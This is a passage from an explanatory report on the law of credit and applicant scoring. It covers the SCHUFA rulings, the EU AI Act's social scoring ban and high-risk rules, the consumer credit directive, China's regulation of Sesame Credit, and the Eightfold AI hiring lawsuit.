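The 2023 judgment makes that harder, because it treats the bureau's scoring, which involves no human, as the automated decision if the buyer relies heavily on the score. Suppose a bank sends every application with a score below 600 to a clerk, who refuses 97 out of 100. A low score still almost always leads to refusal, so Article 22 still applies. If the clerk studied payslips and approved 40 of the 100, the score would probably no longer be decisive and Article 22 would not apply, but the applicants would have had a real review. Courts have not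 said where the line falls between these two cases.

An applicant who sees only her own refusal cannot know the bank's numbers. The BGH dealt with this problem on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer 2026) describes one of them. A man had received an unexplained table of scores in which the payment probabilities SCHUFA gave to a single bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. A court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to reveal the most influential weights, and SCHUFA appealed.

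The BGH ruled that a person only needs to show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavorable decision around the same time. Courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless the bureau proves otherwise. Six regional appeals courts had required more proof. One objection was that banks must by law assess creditworthiness independently, but the judges replied that this duty is not evidence of how much weight the score has in practice. They also held that a list of data types rated from "++" to "--" does not explain a score, and rejected a blanket claim of trade secrecy.

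SCHUFA still presented the outcome as a win, because the BGH overturned the Dresden judgments and sent all four cases back, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. The BGH disagreed, so someone who is merely curious about a score has no right under the GDPR to learn how SCHUFA weighted it. In a comment for the news site netzpolitik.org, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Hubrig welcomes the presumption but complains that people may find out how their score was calculated only after they have lost the loan or the apartment.

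The rule resembles the one in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, where Americans could not sue if their false alerts had not reached anyone. Germans are better off in one respect, because they can see their stored data and have errors corrected without first being refused. Section 37a does not mention harm, so it might also give them the weights before a refusal. But if it covers only automated decisions, as the regulators believe, courts may require a refusal there too.

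Renters may benefit least from the new presumption because it applies when the bureau has sent a score to the company that rejected the applicant, whereas some tenants give landlords their SCHUFA reports themselves.

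## The European bans on social scoring and on social-network data in lending

Germany's new scoring law bans the use of social network data in response to lenders that scored people on their online activity. One of the first was Lenddo, founded in 2011, which made small loans in the Philippines and Colombia to people with little or no credit history. Applicants gave it access to accounts such as Facebook and Gmail, and its software scored them partly on whom they knew. A friend who fell behind on a Lenddo loan could lower an applicant's score. Lenddo later stopped lending and sold its scoring to banks.

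Scoring people on their friends spreads errors further than a shared credit file does. If Ana's lender did this, the stranger's late payment in her file could lower her friends' scores as well as hers. Górski cites a 2016 theoretical model by Yanhao Wei and colleagues in which people who want better scores may form fewer ties and stick to people like themselves.

### What a phone and an email address predict

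Lenders can learn a lot about borrowers without social-network data. In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay. It also recorded ten simple pieces of data that any website can collect, including the customer's type of device, email provider and time of purchase, and whether they typed their name in lowercase.

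The researchers compared these traces with the credit bureau's score for the same customers. If you pick one customer who defaulted and one who paid, the bureau score ranks the defaulter as riskier 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. The traces alone do so 69.6 percent of the time, and the two combined 73.6 percent. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the difference between a customer with a median credit score and one at the 80th percentile.

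The gain from combining the traces with credit files suggests that the traces contain information the files lack. Some of that information is about income, since an iPhone is a good sign that its owner is well off. The study covers small purchases from one shop, and the traces might predict less well if customers knew a lender was watching, since they could easily change habits such as typing their names without capitals.

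### What Article 5(1)(c) forbids

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans what is commonly called social scoring. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered only public authorities and those acting for them. The EU's data protection authorities supported the ban in June 2021 but objected that private companies could score people in the same way. The final text covers companies too.

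A practice breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions. Someone must sell, put into service or use an AI system that evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behavior or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The resulting score must lead to worse treatment, and that treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior.

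The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret most of these conditions broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behavior includes paying debts and obeying traffic rules. The ban can cover a company that treats someone badly because of a score another company calculated, an interpretation the Commission takes from the EU court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling. It can also apply when a human takes part in the decision, as long as the AI's output is important enough. Ordinary credit scoring could meet all of these conditions, so the ban's reach depends mostly on what counts as an unrelated context or disproportionate treatment.

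The guidelines give examples on both sides of the line.

| Who scores people | Banned | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Uses spending data from a bank, unrelated to eligibility for life insurance, to refuse cover or raise the price | Charges a driver more for speeding recorded by a device, in proportion to the risk |
| Lender or credit agency | Decides on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Assesses a borrower's income, expenses and debts under consumer protection law |
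| Welfare agency | Estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or an internet connection | Checks for fraud using lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit |

The article's test is whether the harm occurs in a different context from the one the data came from. The guidelines add the question of whether the data has an "apparent connection" to the purpose of the score. They do not specify whether a statistical correlation is enough, but their examples suggest that it isn't. The Commission considers an internet connection irrelevant, for example, even though an agency might well find that it helps predict fraud.

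On that reading, American car insurers would have trouble defending their use of credit history in Europe if AI produced the scores. The link between credit history and claims remains unexplained, and the practice looks much like the banned life insurance example. GM's sales of driving records would be easier to defend under Article 5, because hard braking is obviously connected to accidents, but the GDPR's limits on reusing data would still apply.

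### A landlord who buys a credit score

The guidelines do not discuss landlords, such as one who turns down an applicant for an apartment in Europe because her credit bureau score is too low.

| Condition | Does Ana's case meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system produces the score | Depends on how the bureau built it |
| The score evaluates her over a period of time | Probably, since her file covers several years |
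| It is based on social behavior or personal characteristics | Yes, because paying debts counts |
| It leads to worse treatment | Yes, if the score was important to the refusal |
| The context is unrelated | Doubtful |
| Or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate | Possibly |

The landlord can argue that rent is a monthly bill, so a record of unpaid bills seems related to renting. Ana can answer that lenders supplied the records for lending, and that credit reports have not been shown to predict a good tenancy. Under the guidelines, the companies that supply and use a system must show that they process only data related to the context.

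Ana's better argument may be that the penalty is disproportionate. The Commission's examples of banned scoring include a city that cuts residents' benefits partly because they returned library books late. Losing an apartment over one small late payment is similar, especially if Ana earns plenty to cover the rent. The landlord also can't rely on the Commission's assurance to lenders that they are safe if they follow the consumer protection laws on which data they may use, because no such EU law covers landlords.

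The ban on social scoring probably wouldn't affect most landlords' credit checks and could apply only to the harshest refusals. A landlord who bought a score based on applicants' social media accounts would be much more likely to violate it.

### Why credit scoring is high-risk instead

The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use instead of banning it. The reason given in the directive on consumer credit is that these systems determine people's access to money or to "essential services such as housing, electricity, and telecommunication services." Lawmakers therefore knew that people other than lenders use credit scores, and responded by regulating how companies build and run the scores.

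A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data used to build it, document how it works, keep records of its operation, and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses one must assign competent staff to that oversight and assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Górski notes that the Act has special provisions for financial institutions, which banking regulators already supervise. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes pricing life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

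These duties could make a score more accurate and less biased, but they would do little for someone with one wrong record in their file. They also don't limit who may buy the score.

The duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU governments gave it final approval in June 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring and the later one to AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market by its deadline is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, so lenders have a reason to keep old models running.

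### Whether a simple scorecard is AI

Many credit scores come from logistic regression, the formula behind Ana's score, and the industry has repeatedly questioned whether that counts as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. Poretschkin traces how the law became unclear on this point. The first draft listed statistical methods as AI, and critics objected that the list would cover much conventional software. A later draft named logistic regression as an example of machine learning, but the final Act dropped the lists.

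The Commission published separate guidelines on the definition in 2025, but they made it less clear. One paragraph excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional" methods such as logistic regression, on the grounds that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under the Act, however, the ability to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing.

Poretschkin proposes grading systems by how much the data, rather than a person, determines their structure. At the lowest level, simple logistic regression, a person chooses the variables and the form of the equation, and the data determines only the weights. At the next level, the data also determines the choice among options that people have listed, such as which variables to include. At higher levels, an algorithm builds the structure itself, for example by choosing where to divide incomes into bands. If the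 Commission meant to exclude logistic regression, the law doesn't cover the lowest level, does cover the highest levels, and may or may not cover the one in between. But setting the weights is arguably already a form of inference, in which case the law covers every level.

To test the scheme, Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same borrowers' records.

| | Semi-automated scorecard | Manual scorecard |
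|---|---|---|
| Who divided variables into bands | An algorithm | People, using tables of default rates |
| Who chose the variables | An algorithm, one at a time | People, using a fixed cutoff for predictive power |
| How the weights were set | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| How often it ranks a defaulter as riskier than a payer | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Likely to count as AI | Yes | Unclear |

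A lender might therefore avoid the high-risk rules by having its staff do a little more of the work, with almost no loss of accuracy. It would also avoid the social scoring ban, because Article 5 applies only to AI systems. The GDPR's right against automated decisions would still cover both scorecards, because it applies whether or not the software is AI.

### What lenders may look at

The European Union's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), avoids this problem because its limits apply to any credit assessment, whether AI, a scorecard or a loan officer makes it. EDPS (2021), the EU's data protection supervisor, had urged lawmakers to specify which data lenders should and should not use, and to ban sensitive data explicitly.

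The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. They may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, such as data on health, religion and ethnic origin. They also may not use data from social networks, even if they find it in a credit database.

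A Lenddo-style loan therefore breaks the rules in the EU. The furniture shop's ten traces are less clear, because a phone's operating system is neither sensitive data nor information from a social network. The stronger objection is that an operating system is not a financial circumstance. The requirement to use financial circumstances works like California's list of permitted factors in car insurance. But the directive exempts some short, interest-free payment delays that shops grant their own customers, so the furniture shop itself might still be allowed to use the traces.

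Two other provisions would help Ana with her lender. The lender cannot base its assessment exclusively on credit history, so it has to consider her income as well as the false late payment. She can also demand an explanation, give her view and ask for a review whenever automated processing is involved, a lower threshold than Article 22 of the GDPR sets.

The directive also requires that people be told within 30 days when a missed payment is entered in a credit database. That would have helped Journey Butler, the Florida borrower who did not know she owed a student loan payment. It might not help Ana, because the notice about the stranger's debt could go to the stranger.

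These limits cover consumer credit, not renting, insurance or hiring. The directive lets only supervised creditors that comply with the GDPR use the databases for assessing creditworthiness. This is probably a rule about which lenders can have access, rather than a ban on landlords using the databases, because the directive explains access in terms of fair competition between lenders.

### Enforcement so far

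The directive's rules apply from November 20, 2026, according to the European Parliament, so there has been no time for enforcement. Many countries may not have rules to enforce yet, because a directive binds private lenders only through national legislation. On October 1 the Commission gave Portugal and 15 other member states two months to pass that legislation, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026). The Commission can take those that missed the deadline to the EU's court.

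The social scoring ban has had longer to work. It has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. National regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its annual worldwide revenue (Pingen 2025). When the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any action under the ban.

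The lack of cases might mean that the ban deters companies, that regulators are not looking, or that the conditions are too vague to use. Kiefer, in *AI Act in practice*, writes that the Act contains many undefined legal terms, and the social scoring ban has several, including "unrelated" and "disproportionate." The guidelines were meant to help, but the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out on its page *Prohibited practices* that they are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Only the EU's court can settle what the words mean, and it can't do so until someone brings a case.

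The guidelines also make the ban partly circular. Scoring may fall outside the ban if it complies with the laws for its sector, uses relevant data and treats people proportionately, while scoring that uses irrelevant data will usually violate the GDPR already. The Commission's own examples fit this pattern, as two of them resemble systems that ended before the AI Act existed. One resembles a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which the government abandoned after it was found unconstitutional. Another resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the guidelines mention that a Dutch court found a related risk-scoring system unlawful in 2020.

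The ban still adds to those laws. It allows higher fines than the GDPR, whose maximum is 4 percent of revenue or €20 million, and it applies to companies that only sell a prohibited system. If a landlord asked Ana to agree to a score based on her social media accounts, as Lenddo asked its borrowers, her consent would not make a prohibited score legal.

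## Sesame Credit in China

China has relied on licensing to control private credit scores. In 2015 its central bank invited eight companies to prepare to offer credit reports on individuals, but by 2017 it had found none of them fit for a license. Sesame Credit, the best known of their scores, remains in use. Its owner no longer offers it for lending, its original purpose, but people with good scores can rent things without a deposit.

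### Eight companies with six months to prepare

In January 2015 the People's Bank of China gave eight companies six months to prepare to provide credit information services. According to SHINE's *Central bank allows private firms to provide credit information services*, the bank wanted private bureaus to complement its own credit database. Chen and Grossklags (2020) report in *An Analysis of the Current State of the Consumer Credit Reporting System* that by 2014 this database covered 857 million people but had credit records for only 350 million of them.

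The e-commerce company Alibaba knew a lot about many of the others. Its payments affiliate, Ant Financial, was one of the eight and introduced Sesame Credit (Zhima Credit in Chinese) that same month. Ant Financial said in its announcement that the service was for people who might never have had a bank loan or credit card but who shopped online, paid utility bills on time and had kept the same phone number for years. Sesame Credit could draw on data about more than 300 million registered users of Alibaba's marketplaces and on payment histories from Alipay, Ant's payment app.

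The Sesame score runs from 350 to 950 and has five inputs.

| Input | Examples |
|---|---|
| Credit history | Credit card repayments, utility bills |
| Behavior and preference | Websites visited, kinds of products bought |
| Fulfillment capacity | Use of financial products, Alipay balance |
| Personal characteristics | Home address and time spent there, phone number |
| Interpersonal relationships | Friends' online characteristics, contact with them |

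American credit scores come almost entirely from records like those in the first row. Ant also said that the weights could vary with a user's profile. Two Sesame users could therefore lose different numbers of points for the same late payment, whereas the formula behind Ana's score deducts 20 points for everyone.

As at Lenddo, a person's friends could affect the score. Chen and Grossklags point out that this makes the system harder to avoid, because people who refuse to be scored are still partly included through friends and relatives who accept.

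### New uses from the first day

American credit scores spread gradually to landlords and insurers, whereas Ant announced most of the other uses for Sesame Credit on the day it introduced the score. The visa and hospital uses came later.

| Use | What happens | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Car rental | High scorers pay no deposit | More rentals for the merchant, more Alipay payments for Ant |
| Hotels | High scorers book and stay without paying in advance | Easier bookings |
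| Housing and jobs | Landlords and employers check applicants' scores | Better decisions, which would make the score worth paying for |
| Online dating | Users check a possible date's score, with permission | Avoiding dishonest people |
| Visas | Canada accepts a Sesame report as a financial statement from 750 points, Latvia from 700 | Less paperwork for travelers, who are good customers |
| Shanghai hospitals | Patients with 650 points pay once, after treatment | Fewer payments per visit, all through Alipay |

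Ant gave the reasons for the score's use in hiring and dating. The reasons for its other uses are mostly inferred from how the services work. Some researchers cited by Chen and Grossklags think such scores mainly turn creditworthiness into loyalty to the company that issues them. Chen and Grossklags consider this explanation insufficient because finance and public services remained the main uses.

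A hypothetical umbrella-rental company shows why a merchant would want the score. The company earns 2 yuan per rental, and each lost umbrella costs 30 yuan to replace. When it requires a deposit, it gets 1,000 rentals a month and earns 2,000 yuan. If it waives the deposit for people who score at least 650, rentals rise to 1,600, but 2 percent of them end with a lost umbrella. The company then earns 3,200 yuan and loses 960, leaving 2,240. If lower scorers renting without a deposit lost 10 percent of umbrellas, the company would lose an average of 3 yuan on each rental to them and earn only 2, so it would still require deposits from them.

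Deposit-free rental is close to lending, because the company hands over an item and has to predict whether the customer will return it. Rona-Tas would still call this use of the score off-label, but the score suits rental better than dating. Ant's announcement contained no evidence that people who pay their electricity bills on time make honest partners, and dating is the kind of unrelated context that the EU's ban on social scoring addresses.

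The consequences of a low score also vary. At the umbrella stand, low scorers only pay the deposit that everyone used to pay, but a job applicant might not get the job. Chen and Grossklags worry that people who avoid Sesame Credit could be partly shut out of public services such as libraries and medical care.

### Why the central bank refused

By April 2017 none of the eight companies had a license. Wan Cunzhi, who ran the central bank's credit information bureau, explained why in Caixin's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System* (2017).

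Wan's first objection was that each company was building a closed loop around its own business, which made it hard to share credit data widely. A credit bureau is useful to lenders because it pools their records. If someone borrows 5,000 yuan from each of four lenders that don't share data, each lender sees only 5,000 of the 20,000 yuan owed.

He also saw a conflict of interest, because each company belonged to a larger group. Ant, for example, also made loans through Ant Credit. A bureau owned by a lender might score its own group's customers generously or keep useful data from rivals. Wan said the companies did not fully understand the rules on collecting credit information, so their reports might contain errors. Chen and Grossklags add that he cited the public's unprecedented demand for privacy.

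Wan did not rule out licenses later, and the companies kept testing their scores. Meanwhile, online lenders were complaining that people borrowed on one platform to repay another without the lenders' knowledge, according to Caixin's *China's First Centralized Online Personal Credit Database Takes Shape* (2018). The central bank responded with a shared bureau called Baihang, which received a three-year license in February 2018 and opened that May. The National Internet Finance Association, a quasi-government industry body, held 36 percent of it, and the eight companies held 8 percent each (Caixin, *New Personal Credit Agency Signs Up First Batch of Lenders*, 2018).

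Shared ownership kept any one company from controlling the bureau, but it did not make the companies share their data. Chen and Grossklags cite a 2019 interview in which Sesame Credit's general manager said it shared no data with Baihang. They also found no clear evidence that any of the eight companies had completely ended its own service.

### The box that was already checked

In the first week of January 2018, Alipay gave users a report on their spending in the past year. The opening page had a pre-checked box that enrolled them in Sesame Credit, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba’s payments affiliate apologises for opting in users for credit scoring system*. According to Privacy International's *Chinese regulator rebukes Ant Financial for automatic credit scoring enrollment*, the main complaint was that enrollment gave Ant the right to share information on people's income,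 savings and shopping habits with third parties, and that Ant had not properly told them so. Alipay had 520 million users, but the box could enroll only those who opened the report and overlooked the box.

The central bank told Alipay to apologize and correct its automatic enrollment of users in Sesame Credit (Caixin, *Alipay's Owner Apologizes for Automatic Credit System Enrollment*, 2018). Ant reversed the default within days and said it was "deeply sorry" for the "misunderstanding and panic," Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported. The internet regulator then summoned the company's representatives and told them they had fallen short of national standards on personal information. The detailed standard on personal information did not take effect until May 2018, and Chen and Grossklags note that it is only a recommendation.

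Unlike GM's consent screens, Alipay's box lasted only days, partly because people were opening the page it was on and posting it online that same week. Alipay also needed the central bank's permission to process payments, so Ant had good reason to respond quickly.

### Out of lending

Regulators were also cleaning up online lending, much of it unlicensed. In February 2018 Ant announced that Sesame Credit would temporarily stop serving unlicensed banks, consumer finance companies and online lenders, according to Caixin's *Ant Financial’s Zhima Credit to Stop Serving Unlicensed Partners* (2018). Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had just withdrawn a nationwide trial of its own score at regulators' request. In 2019 Ant announced that it had stopped all use of the Sesame score in finance because of central bank regulation, according to Liu and Xu's *Sesame (Zhima) Score* (2019).

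The People's Bank of China's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Reporting Services* (2021), in force since January 2022, made this a general requirement. They differ from the American Fair Credit Reporting Act in several ways.

| Subject | China's rules | The American Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may run a consumer credit bureau | Only a company with a central bank license | Any company that follows the Act |
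| Consent | Required to collect data and to look at a report, except for legally public information | Mainly for employers |
| Bad entries | Removed five years after the conduct ends | Usually removed after seven years |
| What a score may contain | Nothing irrelevant to the person's credit status | No general requirement of relevance |
| Scoring models | Reported to the central bank | No general duty to report |

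People also get two free reports a year and the right to dispute errors. Companies already doing this work without a license had until mid-2023 to comply.

Financial institutions may not buy credit services from an unlicensed company. The maximum fine for doing so is only 30,000 yuan (about $4,700), though the central bank can also order them to stop. The central bank has punished unlicensed sellers much more heavily. In December 2020 it took nearly 20 million yuan ($3.1 million) in fines and confiscated money from Pengyuan, one of the original eight, according to Caixin's *China's Regulatory Wave Hits the Credit Reporting Industry* (2021).

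Tian Di, a central bank official, told Caixin that platforms could still use their data internally. To pass it to another company lawfully, a platform must either become a shareholder in a licensed bureau or have one process the data. Ant can therefore assess its own customers using its own records, but it can't sell a bank a Sesame score directly.

### What a Sesame score gets today

Sesame Credit is now mostly a rewards program that also waives deposits. In November 2026 it began offering users with at least 650 points a subscription to a new Onvo L90, an electric SUV, from 2,999 yuan a month without a deposit, according to TechWeb's *芝麻分650分可免押金订阅乐道L90* (2026). Since October 2025 a separate brand, Zhima 800, has served people who score at least 800. 亿邦动力网's *芝麻信用权益升级，800分可免费升房领霸王餐* (2026), an e-commerce news report, lists hotel room upgrades and free meals among the benefits.

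The legal basis for the car subscription is less clear than Ant's open advertising suggests. The 2022 rules cover any company that effectively supplies credit reporting to others, even if it calls the service "credit scoring." They define credit information as information that serves "financial and other activities." Read literally, that could include a score that helps a car company decide whether to ask for a deposit. But the ban on buying from unlicensed companies applies only to financial institutions, so a rental company that relies on the score doesn't violate that ban.

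Deposit-free rental still raises privacy concerns in China. A November 2026 commentary on the Chongqing news site 华龙网, *两江漫评丨莫借风控之名 让“免押租赁”沦为隐私“收割场*, warned companies not to use risk control as an excuse to harvest renters' personal data.

### The government's social credit system

Foreign reports have often confused Sesame Credit with the Chinese government's social credit system. For example, Hong Kong Free Press described the checked box and then a planned national score that might rate people's loyalty to the Communist Party. It said Sesame Credit might someday supply data for that score.

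Chen and Grossklags explain that the government's system works mainly by putting people and companies on blacklists for bad conduct and "redlists" for good conduct. Government departments cooperate on the punishments and rewards. In the best-known punishment, authorities have publicly named people who fail to repay debts and barred them from flights and high-speed trains. The system is mandatory, and in 2020 it was still not unified nationwide. Sesame Credit is a company's optional score, and a low one doesn't bar anyone from trains.

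Chinese law makes a similar distinction. A regulation in Liaoning province, *辽宁省社会信用条例* (2021), separates "public credit information" from government bodies and courts from "market credit information," which comes from businesses and trade associations. A draft national law, *中华人民共和国社会信用体系建设法*, treats conduct as untrustworthy only if a state body has formally found it to be so. Liu and Xu likewise treat the Sesame score, social credit scores and FICO-type scores as three different things.

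But the two systems are connected, and Chen and Grossklags describe private credit reporting as the commercial arm of social credit. In 2016, Ant signed an agreement with the state planning agency to cooperate on joint rewards and punishments. The government's national social credit website gave access to ten companies' scores, including Sesame Credit's. Sesame Credit collected public records, which can include court blacklists, so a person blacklisted for an unpaid debt might lose Sesame points too. One stated aim of the 2022 rules is to strengthen the social credit system.

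### What licensing achieved and what it cost

The central bank ended the Sesame score's use in lending within about four years of its launch, without going to court, while the FTC took nine years to stop Trans Union's marketing lists. Licensing worked faster because the central bank could refuse permission without proving that the score had harmed anyone.

Rona-Tas proposes banning off-label uses of credit scores, but almost the reverse happened in China, where those uses survived and the score's use in lending ended. This fits the central bank's job as regulator, since bad loans can threaten the financial system in a way that lost umbrellas don't. The rule against irrelevant data in scores also does little for Sesame users, because it applies to credit reporting agencies and Ant's service operates without a license.

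Limits on sharing credit data hurt people without credit records, whom Sesame Credit was meant to help. The Center for Financial Development and Regtech Research at Tsinghua University (2022), in *“征信新规”下的信用数据分享问题研究*, found that data from outside traditional lending had widened access to credit and helped smaller banks manage risk, but had also increased the dangers to privacy. Licensed bureaus can still supply such data, but there are few of them. The central bank licensed Pudao, the second after Baihang, in 2020. Ant and several partners applied for a license for a third, Qiantang, in 2021. More than two years later, the central bank's governor was still promising to guide the application, Xie reported in January 2024.

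The licensed bureaus also give the state a larger role. A Beijing state-owned company is Pudao's largest shareholder, with 35 percent, according to Caixin's *Shanghai SOE to Lead New Personal Credit Reporting Firm* (2025), which also describes plans for another state-led bureau. Reuters reported in *China's central bank accepts Ant's application for financial holding company* that state-backed investors would hold 48 percent of Qiantang and Ant 35 percent, and that the venture would be built on data about more than a billion users. State ownership partly answers Wan's objection to lender-owned bureaus, but it creates a new conflict of interest if the state wants the data for purposes besides credit.

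The Chinese government could, however, get private data without licensing. Sesame Credit's 2019 privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal information without consent for public security or when a government body required it. Most of the other companies whose policies Chen and Grossklags studied had similar clauses. In 2020 Ant and Tencent helped the government build the health codes that determined who could move around during the pandemic, and neither needed a credit-reporting license.

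## AI scores for job applicants: the Eightfold case

In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a California company whose software ranks applicants for more than 100 employers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to a company that scores people for others only if it counts as a consumer reporting agency, and the applicants argue that Eightfold does. Any company in the United States may do this kind of scoring. In China a credit bureau needs a license, which is why the central bank could push Sesame Credit out of lending.

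Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. Since 2022 she has applied for jobs at PayPal, Microsoft, Netflix and other Eightfold customers, and none of those applications led to an interview. Sruti Bhaumik, who has managed projects for more than ten years, got an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after she applied for a job in responsible AI. Neither woman has seen a score. The law firm Jones Walker reports that Kistler told The New York Times she couldn't address whatever the problem was without feedback.

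### What the software allegedly does

The applicants' lawyers drew mostly on Eightfold's own patent, privacy policy and marketing for their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026). The link Kistler had to use to apply on PayPal's website contained "eightfold.ai/careers." The lawyers allege that Eightfold supplements a résumé with information from LinkedIn, the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, the employer's records and its own data on earlier applicants. Eightfold's privacy policy mentions inferences about a person's "behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes." According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software labels a person as a "team player" or an "introvert."

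An Eightfold engineer has described how the company calculates its "Match Score." A large language model first compares the résumé with the job description, and it can treat a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer as similar. The software then measures how much the applicant's skills overlap with the job's, whether her job titles lead up to it, and how much she resembles the hiring manager and strong performers in the same role. It also predicts her future job titles and how likely she is to join a company of that kind. A final model combines these measures into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5.

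That model learned from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Eightfold's marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples. Unlike a credit score, which is based on whether borrowers paid, a match score is based at least partly on employers' decisions, which may be a poor measure of how well people worked. The company also advertises that its platform learns from "every talent decision." If recruiters interview only people with high scores and the model learns from those interviews, its predictions will partly confirm themselves. Rona-Tas's turbo performativity, in which companies feed the results of old scores into new ones, works the same way.

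The lawyers say that employers typically review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the rest before a person looks at them. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter opens only the 50 applications that score 4 or more. Nobody reads the résumé of an applicant who scores 3.5, even if she meets every requirement the employer announced.

Eightfold denies much of this. Its spokesperson, Kurt Foeller, told Reuters that the systems use only information that candidates provide or employers share, and that "We do not scrape social media and the like," according to TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. This seems to conflict with the privacy policy as the lawyers describe it, but a privacy policy lists what a company may do and doesn't prove that outside data affected anyone's score. The claims that Eightfold used the women's location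 data, cookies and device activity are even weaker, because the lawyers make them only "upon information and belief," and a company can collect such data on its website without using it to score anyone.

### Is Eightfold a reporting agency?

Eightfold moved the case from state to federal court and in April 2026 asked the judge to dismiss it. The table compares Eightfold's position with the applicants'. Eightfold's first two answers come from its motion and reply, as summarized in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) and *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The third comes from a company paper that the applicants' lawyers quote.

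| Part of the Act's definitions | The applicants | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| The company assembles or evaluates information on people | It gathers data from beyond the application, keeps it and grades people with it | Its software analyzes information that applicants provide, and it compiles no dossiers from outside sources |
| It does so to supply reports to third parties | It sells scores to Microsoft, PayPal and others | It sells no reports, only software that employers build into their own systems for internal use |
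| The reports bear on character, personal characteristics or similar matters | They cover attitudes, intelligence and likely success | A score is not a stand-alone rating of a person, only a match with one job |

Eightfold would struggle to dispute the definition's purpose requirement, since it sells the score as a hiring tool.

The Act weakens Eightfold's answer about outside data because it defines a reporting agency as a firm that assembles *or* evaluates information. Software that grades a résumé evaluates it even if it looks at nothing else. Eightfold's point that it compares applicants with a particular job doesn't help much either, since tenant-screening companies compare applicants with each landlord's criteria and are still reporting agencies.

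Eightfold's best argument is that the employer does the evaluating. Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer in Florida, defends it in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He points out that a company selling database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. He wants courts to ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system. He also argues that AI software only responds when somebody activates it, so its developer never chooses to assess anyone. That last argument would also excuse credit bureaus, which calculate most scores only when a lender asks for one.

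His questions are useful, though, and the answers depend on where the data goes. Suppose a bank runs scoring software on its own computers, using only the résumés it has received. The vendor supplies the tool and learns nothing about Ana. But if the vendor keeps the résumé Ana sent to the bank and uses it to score her when she applies to a hospital a year later, the hospital's score depends on information she never gave the hospital. The vendor is then passing information between employers, much as a credit bureau does between lenders.

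The applicants' lawyers claim that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and that its policy lets it use the data to evaluate the same person for other jobs, or to evaluate other people. They do not show that PayPal's copy of Kistler's application ever affected her score at Microsoft. But at this stage, as in the driving-data case, the judge must generally accept plausible allegations, so Eightfold's denial is not enough on its own.

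The two sides also disagree about how broadly the 1970 Act applies. The applicants' lawyers quote a speaker in that year's debate who feared that "a stolid and unthinking machine" could make a person unemployable. Eightfold told the court that the Act is "a lasting solution — just to a different problem," and that it does not cover all software that handles personal information.

Both sides finished their briefs in July 2026. The case was still open in early October, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed it among the suits testing new theories of liability.

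### Spokeo, LinkedIn and the withdrawn circular

The closest precedent for the applicants is the FTC's 2012 case against Spokeo, a website that merged data from social networks and other sources into profiles of individuals. The profiles could include age, hobbies, religion and photographs. The FTC alleged that Spokeo became a consumer reporting agency by advertising them to recruiters and personnel departments. In 2010 Spokeo had added terms saying it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC considered this inadequate because the company did not make sure that existing customers stopped using the profiles for hiring. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle.

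The FTC's case against Spokeo helps Kistler mainly by supporting the view that a company can become a reporting agency through what it sells and to whom, whatever it calls itself. But Spokeo had profiles of people who had never dealt with it, and it openly sold those profiles. Eightfold says it does neither. The Spokeo case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's reading of the Act.

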